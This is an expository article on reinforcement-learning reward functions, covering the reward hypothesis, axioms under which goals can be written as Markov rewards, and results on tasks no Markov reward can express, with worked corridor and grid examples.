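# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: the reward hypothesis, and how the choice of reward shapes what agents learn

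## Reward, return and policy, and what the reward hypothesis claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program, called the agent, acts on an environment, which might be a board game, a robot's surroundings or a financial market. Nobody shows it the right action. At each step it acts on what it observes, then receives a number, called the reward, and a new observation. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. To get a particular behaviour from the agent, a designer therefore has to find a reward that the behaviour maximises. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, has proposed that such a reward exists for every goal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis.

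### States, policies and returns in a five-cell corridor

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest state and action. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

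Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these ideas with a corridor of five cells. The two end cells are exits, and a run (an "episode") ends when the agent enters one. The three cells between them are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the left, and the agent moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering the right exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

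Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

An agent that starts in cell 1 and walks right receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent would get on average by starting in that state and following the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

The discount factor γ keeps infinite sums finite and also affects which behaviour the agent prefers. With γ = 0 the agent counts only the next reward, so the prize makes no difference to it until it stands in cell 3. With γ = 1 an agent in cell 2 has no reason to hurry, because it can step left, turn round and still collect the full 1. With γ = 0.9 going straight from cell 2 is worth 0.9, and the detour is worth 0.729. Murphy gives one interpretation of γ, which is that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. If a step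 lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. The designer therefore has to decide how far ahead the agent should care about rewards, as well as what the rewards are.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to hurry and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every move, leaving the prize and γ = 0.9 unchanged. The table gives the return for each first move, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

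| Start | Prize only: left | Prize only: right | Prize and toll: left | Prize and toll: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | **0.81** | **−0.5** | −0.545 |
| Cell 2 | 0.729 | **0.9** | −0.95 | **−0.05** |
| Cell 3 | 0.81 | **1** | −0.545 | **0.5** |

With the prize alone, the best policy is to go right from every cell. With the toll, the best policy in cell 1 is to leave by the nearer exit and give up the prize, because three tolls outweigh the prize's value from there. Both rewards look like reasonable ways to write "get to the right-hand exit quickly", but their best policies differ in one of the three states.

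A smaller penalty fixes the agent's behavior in this corridor, but not in every corridor. At 0.1 per move, the agent in cell 1 goes right again. In longer corridors, an agent next to the left exit will still walk to the right exit if it is eight moves away, but will take the left exit if the right one is nine moves away. There is no such threshold when the prize is the only reward. A designer who had tested the 0.1 penalty only on short corridors would have no warning of the change.

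### The hypothesis and its history

Sutton put the hypothesis on a web page in 2004. It concerns "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", and the proposal is that people can think of each of these, and think of it well, as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward. The computer scientist Michael Littman gave a lecture on the idea in 2017, and the sentence appears in the 2018 edition of the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, who credit Littman with having suggested it. By the time of Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the hypothesis was familiar enough to count as one of the dogmas. (The other two are the habit of modelling environments more than agents, and the treatment of learning as finding the solution to a task when it might be continual adaptation.)

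Much of the interest in the hypothesis comes from its connection to intelligence, which John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal amounts to maximising reward, then a general method for maximising reward would be enough to build AI. The paper adds that such a method might also be necessary, since any system that achieved all goals would be maximising some reward at least implicitly.

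Sutton draws the same conclusion. In the interview AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton describes reward as a modern way to formulate a goal, so that a general computational ability to maximise it is intelligence "almost by definition". The interviewer, Stephen Hanson, objected that reward could not be sufficient without an account of the agent's internal models of the world. Sutton replied that reward specifies the problem and leaves the method of solution open. An agent may need an elaborate model of its world in order to get reward, and nothing in the hypothesis denies this. (The later thesis that "reward is enough" to produce the abilities that make up intelligence is a separate claim.)

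The argument depends on two premises. One is McCarthy's definition, which is a choice about how to use a word. The other is the reward hypothesis, which can be examined formally, though most of the difficulty is in its wording.

### What each part of the sentence commits one to

Bowling and colleagues analyze the sentence phrase by phrase. They take "goals and purposes" to mean preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Where chance plays a part, the preferences are also between probability distributions over histories. These preferences do not depend on the environment. For example, the goal "out by the right exit, the sooner the better" ranks histories in the same way however long the corridor is. The agent has to work out which of the better histories it can bring about.

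The alternative is to identify a goal with behaviour, for instance with a set of acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues reasonably object that if the goal is already a policy, the agent only has to execute it, which requires little intelligence.

Sutton sometimes requires more than this of a goal. When the podcaster Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next piece of text, Sutton answered that this is not a goal, because predicting text does not change the world. A preference between histories doesn't have to involve changing the world, since someone can simply prefer histories in which the predictions came true. The formal version of the hypothesis therefore covers some things that Sutton would not call goals, which if anything makes it harder to satisfy.

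Maximising expected value means judging options by their average return, so a certain return of 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2 count as equally good. A person who prefers the certain 1 can still be a reward maximiser, but the reward itself must reflect that caution, for example by making the larger prize worth less than twice the smaller one.

The hypothesis also requires rewards to be summed over time. A goal that depends on the best or worst moment of a run is not obviously a sum. Bowling and colleagues interpret "cumulative sum" broadly, letting the discount factor vary with the agent's latest observation and action. If the factor is always 1, the agent maximises total or average reward. If it is a constant below 1, the agent maximises the ordinary discounted return. If it drops to 0 from time to time, experience is divided into separate episodes.

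"Scalar" means a single number, so the designer has to put everything they care about on one scale. Littman and others have remarked that this is awkward for a household robot. The designer would have to decide, for example, how many dollars to assign to a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

The word "received" is easy to overlook, but it restricts what can count as a reward. Suppose someone can score every complete history with a number and ranks gambles by their average score. Then we can always give the agent, at each step, a reward equal to the amount by which that step changed the score of the history so far. These rewards add up to the final score, so the hypothesis holds without further conditions. But each reward may depend on the entire history, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask for a Markov reward,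 one that the agent receives with its latest experience or can compute from it. Whether such a reward exists depends on further conditions on the preferences.

Rewards are required to be Markov partly for practical reasons. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, note that the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that rewards defined on whole histories may not be a reasonable target for learning. Markov rewards are also standard in the field, and they match how economists and biologists talk about the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the price of a solar panel.

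Bowling and colleagues give the remaining phrase, "well thought of", an exact meaning. For any goal, there must be a reward and a discount function that rank all policies just as the goal ranks them. This is much stronger than agreeing on which policy is best. In the corridor, for example, an agent in cell 2 could follow either of two bad policies: pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever, or walking out of the left exit. The prize-only reward gives both a return of 0. With a toll of 0.1, pacing has a return of −1 and leaving has a return of −0.19. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but a designer who considers pacing worse than leaving has a reason to prefer the toll.

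The reward hypothesis does not mention pleasure, although readers often assume that reward means pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas in which pleasure and pain were described as biological signals of reward that do not always match it, as when an athlete trains through pain to reach a goal. Sutton and Haas did not agree on the exact relationship. Sutton told Patel that an animal's reward would in general be to avoid pain and acquire pleasure, perhaps with a component for understanding its environment better. The question of pleasure hardly arises for a machine. Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary": in chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts.

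### Designer and agent

If the reward is arbitrary, somebody has to choose it. Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task. Alice has to decide what the task is, then write a reward function that will lead Bob to do it. In their account, reward is a language in which Alice expresses a task she has already chosen.

The translation can lose information, because Alice may know every detail of the environment while Bob learns only from interaction. Alice may also care about more than reaching a destination. Abel and colleagues use a well-known four-by-three grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that never leaves the start from one that walks into the fire. Alice presumably does distinguish them, so Abel and colleagues allow a task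 to be a ranking of behaviours or of outcomes, as well as a choice of the best one.

The true objective is what Alice wants, and the reward she writes down is a proxy for it. In the corridor, the true objective was to reach the right-hand exit quickly, and the reward with a toll of 0.5 was a poor proxy. Leaving by the left exit earns the most reward under that toll, so an agent that does so has made no mistake. Bowling and colleagues separate the same two roles by the source of the reward, using "subjective goals" when the agent can construct it from its own observations and "objective goals" when an outside observer, such as a designer, supplies it.

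Reward also has a second use that is easy to confuse with stating the task. In a corridor of a thousand cells, an agent that starts by moving at random will almost never reach the prize, so it almost never gets any feedback to learn from. The designer may be tempted to add small payments along the way, which Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, call "bread crumbs". These payments are there to speed up learning, but the agent adds them to the same total as the prize, and if they are badly chosen they change which policy is best. (The practice is known as reward shaping.)

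Often the designer can leave the reward unchanged and let the learning method provide intermediate feedback. In a chess example Sutton gave Patel, the agent learns a value function, which here estimates how likely it is to win. When the agent captures a piece, the estimate rises, and the increase immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. The agent is still rewarded only for winning, so if a capture turns out to lose games, the estimate for such positions falls and the agent stops making that capture.

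### Three separate questions

Arguments about reward often confuse whether a goal can be written as a reward with other questions, such as which reward to use. The goal in the corridor can be written as a reward, because the prize with γ = 0.9 makes going right the best policy from every cell. The reward hypothesis is a general answer to only the first question, so someone could accept it in full and still not know what reward to give a trading program.

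In the five-cell corridor, the prize alone and the prize with a toll of 0.1 have the same best policy, but in a longer corridor their best policies differ. The choice between these rewards therefore matters to a designer who expects the environment to change. Trading has many more candidate rewards, each with a respectable formula, and they favour different strategies.

A trained agent may not do what the designer meant because it has maximised a reward that was a poor proxy for the designer's goal. It may also fail when the reward is good. For example, an agent that has only seen the prize at the right-hand end may have learned to go right. If so, it will keep going right after someone moves the prize to the left.

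## The conditions under which a goal can be written as a reward

Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal can be written as a Markov reward exactly when the preferences that define it satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of choice under risk. The fifth limits how one step may affect preferences over later steps.

### From histories to policies

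A goal in this account ranks probability distributions over histories, so it ranks policies only indirectly. In a given environment, each policy produces a distribution over histories of n steps, and comparing two policies means comparing their distributions. The result can depend on n. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its distribution is always at least as good. A policy that spends its first hundred steps building a bridge is therefore the better one even if its distribution is better only from step 300 onwards. If the two policies keep alternating forever in which has the better distribution, neither ranks above the other.

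Two policies that produce the same histories must therefore rank equally, so a designer cannot prefer one of them because of what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises.

### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Suppose an agent can end up with coffee, tea or nothing, and the outcome may depend on chance. A "lottery" assigns a probability to each outcome.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, either one is better than the other under the goal or both are equally good. Someone with no preference between tea and juice satisfies the axiom if they consider the two equally good, but violates it if they can't compare them.

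Transitivity rules out cycles. If coffee is at least as good as tea, and tea at least as good as nothing, then coffee is at least as good as nothing.

Independence says that when two lotteries share a part, the choice between them should depend only on the parts that differ. Suppose a coin flip gives a drink on heads and nothing on tails. If coffee is better than tea, then coffee on heads must be better than tea on heads, whatever the coin's bias. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by supposing that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. The choice makes no difference if the coin shows tails, and coffee is better if it shows heads, so there is no reason to choose tea.

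Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two options can never be better than both of them, so an agent cannot value randomness for its own sake. This conflicts with many reinforcement-learning algorithms, which give the agent an "entropy bonus" for keeping its choices random. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying the axiom only to lotteries that the environment resolves before the agent starts to act, which leaves out the agent's own randomising.

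The last of the four, continuity, requires that if coffee is better than tea and tea is better than nothing, some gamble between coffee and nothing is exactly as good as tea for certain. A goal that treats an outcome as infinitely bad has no such break-even gamble for that outcome. If no convenience justifies any risk of a fatal accident, a gamble between coffee and the accident is worse than tea at every positive risk and better than tea only at zero risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a goal of this kind needs two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else, with the second used only to break ties in the first.

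Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when one can give each outcome a number, its utility u, such that the better lottery always has the higher average utility. These utilities can be calculated from the break-even points. If getting nothing has utility 0, coffee has utility 3, and tea for certain is as good as a one-in-three chance of coffee, then tea has utility 1. The choice of 0 and 3 is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change any ranking.

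### Why a Markov reward needs a fifth axiom

Here the outcomes are whole histories, and the history-dependent reward from the previous section, which pays the agent for each change in the history's score, becomes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here t is the latest transition (an observation and an action), h is the history before it, and h·t is h followed by t. The four axioms guarantee that u exists, so they are enough for the reward hypothesis if rewards may depend on the whole past.

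A Markov reward assigns each transition a single number, regardless of what came before it. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes this possible by requiring that a transition only scale the preferences over what comes next. If coffee is preferred to tea by some amount, then coffee after a wait must be preferred to tea after the same wait by γ(wait) times that amount, and the same factor must apply to every other pair of continuations.

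An axiom about preferences can't simply refer to "amounts", so Bowling and colleagues express them through lotteries. To claim that A beats B by as much as C beats D is to be indifferent between a fair coin flip over A and D and a fair coin flip over B and C. A biased coin expresses a multiple in the same way. The axiom then requires that each transition t has a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

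1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

where t·A means "t, then A" and ∼ means "equally good". The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. The agent will get A or B with equal chances, one of the two comes with an extra step t in front of it, and the agent does not mind which.

The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that the empty history has utility 0 and

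u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Substituting h for A and the empty history for B in the axiom gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), since the empty history has utility 0. The reward is then u(t). Conversely, this formula makes u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) the same for every h. Setting its values at h = A and h = B equal and rearranging gives back the axiom.

With the empty history fixed at 0, the designer can still multiply all rewards by a positive number without changing the preferences, but adding a constant to every reward changes them. This is why a fixed penalty on every move could change the best policy in the corridor, where episodes can vary in length.

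### Recovering the reward from preferences

Suppose that break-even gambles have given these utilities: 1 for tea, 3 for coffee, 0.4 for waiting and then tea, and 2.2 for waiting and then coffee. The theorem gives two equations for the wait:

0.4 = r(wait) + γ(wait) × 1

2.2 = r(wait) + γ(wait) × 3

Subtracting the first from the second gives 1.8 = 2γ(wait), so γ(wait) = 0.9 and r(wait) = −0.5. Waiting therefore subtracts half a unit and reduces the value of whatever follows by a tenth. The history-based reward would be 3 for coffee served at once and 2.7 for coffee served after a wait. The Markov reward is 3 in both cases, and the discount accounts for the difference.

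Testing the axiom takes a third drink, because two drinks give two equations in two unknowns, which usually have a solution. If juice has utility 2, then waiting for juice must have utility −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3. If its utility under the goal is 1.5 instead, no reward and discount for waiting fit all three drinks.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from comparisons alone. It uses only single transitions and the same transition twice in a row. In the example, waiting once has utility −0.5 and waiting twice has −0.95, which is 1.9 times as much, so again γ(wait) = 0.9. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible transitions, but that number is enormous when observations are camera images.

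### A goal that fails

Suppose an agent makes two button presses, each left or right, and the goal is for the second to differ from the first. Left-right and right-left have a utility of 1, and left-left and right-right have a utility of 0. Ranking lotteries over these sequences by average utility satisfies the first four axioms, so the preferences are rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard.

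They still have no Markov reward. After a left press, right is the better continuation. A discount between 0 and 1 can shrink the gap between two continuations but cannot reverse it, so a right press on its own must have a higher utility than a left press. But after a right press, left is the better continuation, so by the same argument a left press must have the higher utility, which is a contradiction.

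The usual remedy is to add to the state whatever part of the past matters, which here is the first button pressed. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) generalizes this by treating two histories as the same state if they end in the same environment state and lead to the same ranking of everything that could follow. The button task then needs only two states after the first press. Other goals may need infinitely many, even in an environment with only a few states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also starts from preferences over full histories and then reduces the history to a state.

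### Fixed discounts, variable discounts and plain sums

Most reinforcement learning uses one discount factor for every step, but the theorem allows a different one for each transition. Pitis uses the example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths to show that this difference matters. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can never climb back up. The table's middle column gives the utilities Pitis assigns to some of the agent's options. The last column gives the values that follow if γ = 0.9 everywhere and the rewards are chosen to fit the first five rows.

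| Behaviour | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, jump after one step | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, do this after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

Adding a step along the middle path before a prospect worth 80 gives a prospect worth 70, so with a fixed discount γ the step's reward must be 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever therefore always has a higher value than staying on the high path forever, although its assigned utility is far lower. Pitis fits all the utilities by letting the discount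 vary. His values include a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for each step on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 for each step on the middle path.

The assigned utilities don't look irrational, and they satisfy the seven axioms Pitis uses. Four are the familiar ones, and three concern planning. The most important planning axiom is that an agent should rank its plans the same way just before and just after taking an action. The resulting formula has the same form as the one in the Markov reward theorem, except that a discount may exceed 1 as long as distant rewards eventually stop mattering. In a variant of the cliff example, the agent slips from the high path to the middle half the time, and Pitis sets the discount for the high path at 1.2. Trying to stay high and jumping down after a slip still has a finite value of 182.5, because the agent is almost certain to slip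 eventually.

A designer who only wants the best policy can keep a fixed discount. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is a reward that gives the same optimal policy, with the same optimal values, as the original preferences. But that reward can rank the other policies incorrectly. In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, an agent at the top that steps down to the middle and stays there gets −20, and one that stays at the top gets −30. With Pitis's variable discounts, they get −2 and 50. Under the fixed discount, an agent that never discovered the low path would therefore learn to step down to the middle, which is the worse behaviour. Pitis considers this potentially serious, since an agent may never find the optimal policy.

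Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar formula with a simpler extra axiom. Memorylessness requires that the route by which an agent reached a state has no effect on how it ranks what could follow. Together with the four standard axioms, it gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier on the future. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness amounts to temporal γ-indifference with the upper limit of 1 on the discount removed. (A transition that ends the task needs an exception, because nothing after it matters. Shakerinava and colleagues write one into their later version of the axiom.)

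A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. For example, suppose that in a meal a rich starter is worth 2, a salad 1, a steak 10 and soup 5. The rich starter spoils the appetite, so it multiplies the value of the main course by 0.1. Steak is still better than soup after either starter, so the preferences are memoryless. But the rich starter and steak are worth 3 (2 + 0.1 × 10), while the salad and soup are worth 6 (1 + 5), so the better starter followed by the better main course makes the worse meal. Additivity rules this out, so anyone who adds up rewards is assuming that it never happens.

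An even stronger assumption is that only the start and end states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, but not gymnastics or figure skating, where the manner of the performance counts. Under this assumption, the utility of any route is φ(end) − φ(start), where the potential φ assigns a number to each state.

### When the designer holds the preferences

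The argument so far applies to an agent that holds the preferences itself. In practice a designer usually holds them, and Bowling and colleagues cover this case by applying the five axioms to histories of what the designer observes. The designer may see more than the agent does, such as whether a plate a robot has washed is clean underneath.

In their version, the designer also does the discounting, multiplying each reward by the discounts of all earlier transitions, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. In the drinks example, an agent that waits and then gets coffee receives −0.5 followed by 2.7, for a total of 2.2. The drawback is that the agent receives different rewards for the same coffee on different occasions. The alternative is to send the agent the reward and the discount as separate signals.

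The two-button goal can be written as a reward if the designer's observations include information about the past. If each observation records the previous press as well as the current one, she can give a reward of 1 when they differ. The agent must also remember its first press to choose the correct button next.

### Do real goals satisfy the axioms?

People's choices often violate these conditions. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect which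 option a person prefers.

Similar reversals of preference occur as time passes. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives.

They reply that stating a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, and that the theorem assumes only that the goal can be stated rationally. This seems right for the person who takes the $100. She had a plan and failed to carry it out, and a designer building her a savings assistant would probably want the assistant to follow the plan. The reply is less convincing for Allais's choices, because some people stand by both choices after hearing the explanation, so their preference looks like part of the goal. A designer could perhaps restore independence by including the regret of losing a sure million in the history, but then money alone would no longer describe the outcomes.

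Although no experiment on people could refute the theorem, which states only what follows from the axioms, the experiments cast doubt on how many human goals it applies to. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore warn that a reward inferred from a person's behaviour may describe that person's preferences badly unless those preferences satisfy additivity as well as the standard axioms.

Completeness is the hardest axiom to justify as a requirement of rationality. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither choose between two options nor call them equal. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, went further and called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, hard to accept even as an ideal. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of a patient choosing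 between two treatments. One offers 20 more years at 70% quality of life, and the other offers 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, but a patient who cannot decide has not made an arithmetic mistake. She is not necessarily indifferent either. If she were, adding a week to either option should decide the matter, but it may well not.

The standard argument against cyclic preferences does not easily apply to incomplete ones. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she began, but poorer. Someone who cannot compare two options can decline to swap. She can still end up worse off if she swaps one option for a second that she cannot compare with it, and then swaps the second for a third that is worse than the first. To avoid this, she needs a rule such as never accepting anything worse than an option she has already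 given up. Such a rule is not irrational, but it depends on earlier choices, so an agent that follows it has to remember them.

Preferences can have a utility representation without completeness. Aumann developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without the axiom, though one of his theorems was false as stated and Aumann (1964) added stronger assumptions to correct it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and one lottery ranks above another only if all the functions agree. A reward-maximising agent cannot use such a set until somebody specifies what it should do when the functions disagree. A designer may also be unable to compare two outcomes, such as happiness and justice in an example that Abel and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang. If she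 writes a single reward, she ranks them whether or not she means to.

### What a reward of 7 means

The theorem also depends on choices that come before any axiom. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) separate out these choices by comparing goals with language. Rewards are like words, the rules for adding and averaging them are like a grammar, and the meaning lies in the preferences that the result expresses. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, just as a utility of 4.3 has none, since rescaling every utility would change the number without changing the preferences.

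Without discounting, the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4, which is one of their examples, totals 5, and the sequence 0, 0, 0, 6 totals 6, so the second is better. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 2 and 0.75, so the first is better. A list of rewards therefore defines a goal only once the designer has also chosen a discount and a way to rank policies by their totals. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by which one is eventually ahead, a choice Abel and Ho describe as natural but optional.

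On this view, a goal that breaks one of the five axioms can't be expressed in the language of Markov rewards combined by discounting and averaging, but another language may still express it. Abel and Ho cite *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), whose method handles goals such as keeping a running total within a given range by making that total part of the state. Other languages have their own drawbacks. Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, an efficient way to compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, and Abel and Ho suggest that the field chose its rules for combining rewards largely to keep that computation easy.

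## Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

The Markov reward theorem starts from preferences over histories, whereas Abel and colleagues start from behaviour. In their setup, a designer, Alice, knows the environment, takes its states and discount factor as given, and wants a Markov reward that leads a learning agent, Bob, to behave in particular ways. Abel and colleagues prove that no such reward exists for some tasks, and they give a method that finds one whenever one exists.

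### Three definitions of a task

Alice might name a set of acceptable policies, where a policy maps each state to one action. A reward expresses this task if all the acceptable policies have the same return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. She might instead rank policies, for example as great, good or terrible, and then their returns must follow the same order. Or she might rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. This lets her specify how Bob should reach a goal, for example by preferring a slow safe route to a quick dangerous one.

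For each of the three definitions, Abel and colleagues prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. One example with two states and two actions is enough to prove all three results.

### Two rooms and two lights

We can picture the example as a robot that starts in a hall and moves back and forth between the hall and a kitchen forever, whatever it does. In each room it shows a red or a green light. Alice accepts a policy if the two rooms get different colours. Let h be the reward for each colour in the hall and k the reward for each colour in the kitchen. Every round trip is the same, so we only need to compare the policies on one trip.

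| Hall | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Return from one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | green | yes | h(red) + γk(green) |
| green | red | yes | h(green) + γk(red) |
| red | red | no | h(red) + γk(red) |
| green | green | no | h(green) + γk(green) |

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards once. Suppose both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, V. The other two returns then add up to 2V, and neither can exceed V, so both equal V. Any reward function that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

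No reward on the current state works even if Alice lets the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as both beat the other two. The acceptable pair would then have a larger total return than the other pair, which is impossible. Changing the discount factor or how the rooms connect does not help either.

The relaxed standard helps with some other tasks. If Alice objects only to green in both rooms, no reward makes the other three policies equal in value and better than that one. But with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green gives those three policies values of 1.9, 1 and 0.9, and green in both rooms a value of 0.

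No reward on the current state can express "always move in the same direction", for the same reason as in the lights example. On a grid where the state is the agent's position, four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then a step north and a step east are equally good in every cell, so a staircase route, which changes direction, is optimal too.

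Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal if and only if the set consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. A designer can therefore use a Markov reward to permit or forbid actions state by state, but can't make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another. She also can't require randomness. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

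### One best policy or a full ranking

In a weaker sense, rewards can express almost anything. Any single deterministic policy on the current state is optimal under a reward of 0 for the action it chooses in each state and −1 for every other action. Alice could use such a reward to make the robot choose red in the hall and green in the kitchen, and it would then do something she accepts.

However, this reward ranks the other policies badly. Alice likes green in the hall and red in the kitchen just as much, but that policy gets the lowest return of all, −1 − γ on each trip. If the kitchen's green light broke, the robot would show red in both rooms, for a return of −γ, even though it could switch the hall to green.

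Skalse and Abate consider the weaker sense rather trivial. Like Bowling and colleagues, they mostly require the reward to rank all policies correctly, and like Pitis, they worry that training may never find the best policy. This seems right, although most designers don't need a full ranking, since few of them care which of two very bad policies ranks higher.

Under the definition that Abel and colleagues use, even a single acceptable policy can be inexpressible, because another policy may produce the same behaviour. Suppose the robot can never leave the hall, and Alice accepts only the policy "green in the hall, red in the kitchen". The policy "green in both" produces the same behaviour, so the two policies have the same return under every reward. If the robot sometimes started in the kitchen, the reward of 0 and −1 would give them different returns.

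The conditions that Bowling and colleagues set out exclude both examples, for different reasons. The unreachable kitchen breaks their assumption that a goal ranks policies by the histories they produce. They object that an agent with such a goal would have to experience outcomes that cannot occur. The matching task for the lights is a preference over histories, so it satisfies that assumption, but it breaks the temporal γ-indifference axiom, as the two button presses did. Failing these conditions is a good reason to dismiss the unreachable kitchen but a weak reason to dismiss the lights, because wanting two rooms to have different colours is not odd.

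### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues turn the search for a reward into a linear program, an optimisation problem whose constraints are all linear equations or inequalities. This works because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight on each state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Alice knows the environment, so she can calculate the weights, and only the rewards are unknown.

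For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires that they all have the same return and that competing policies have a return at least ε lower. It then finds the rewards that maximize ε. If the largest ε is positive, the program outputs those rewards; otherwise it reports that no suitable reward exists. In the lights example, the acceptable policies have return V, so the two unacceptable policies must each have a return of at most V − ε. But their returns add up to 2V, so ε cannot be above 0.

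The program compares the acceptable policies only with their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Comparing every policy would take too long. Even four states and three actions allow 81 policies, whereas the fringe of two acceptable policies contains at most 16.

Constraints on the fringe are enough because any policy can be improved, one state at a time, until it is optimal. An optimal policy must be acceptable. Otherwise, improving an acceptable policy would at some point produce a better policy on the fringe, which the constraints rule out. Improving an unacceptable policy until it is optimal must therefore produce a fringe policy at least as good as the original. Every acceptable policy is better than that fringe policy, so it is also better than the unacceptable one.

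The calculation can be done efficiently, in polynomial time, if the rewards can be any numbers. If Alice may only use a fixed list of values, such as 0 and 1, matching a ranking of policies becomes NP-hard, and no known method solves it efficiently in general.

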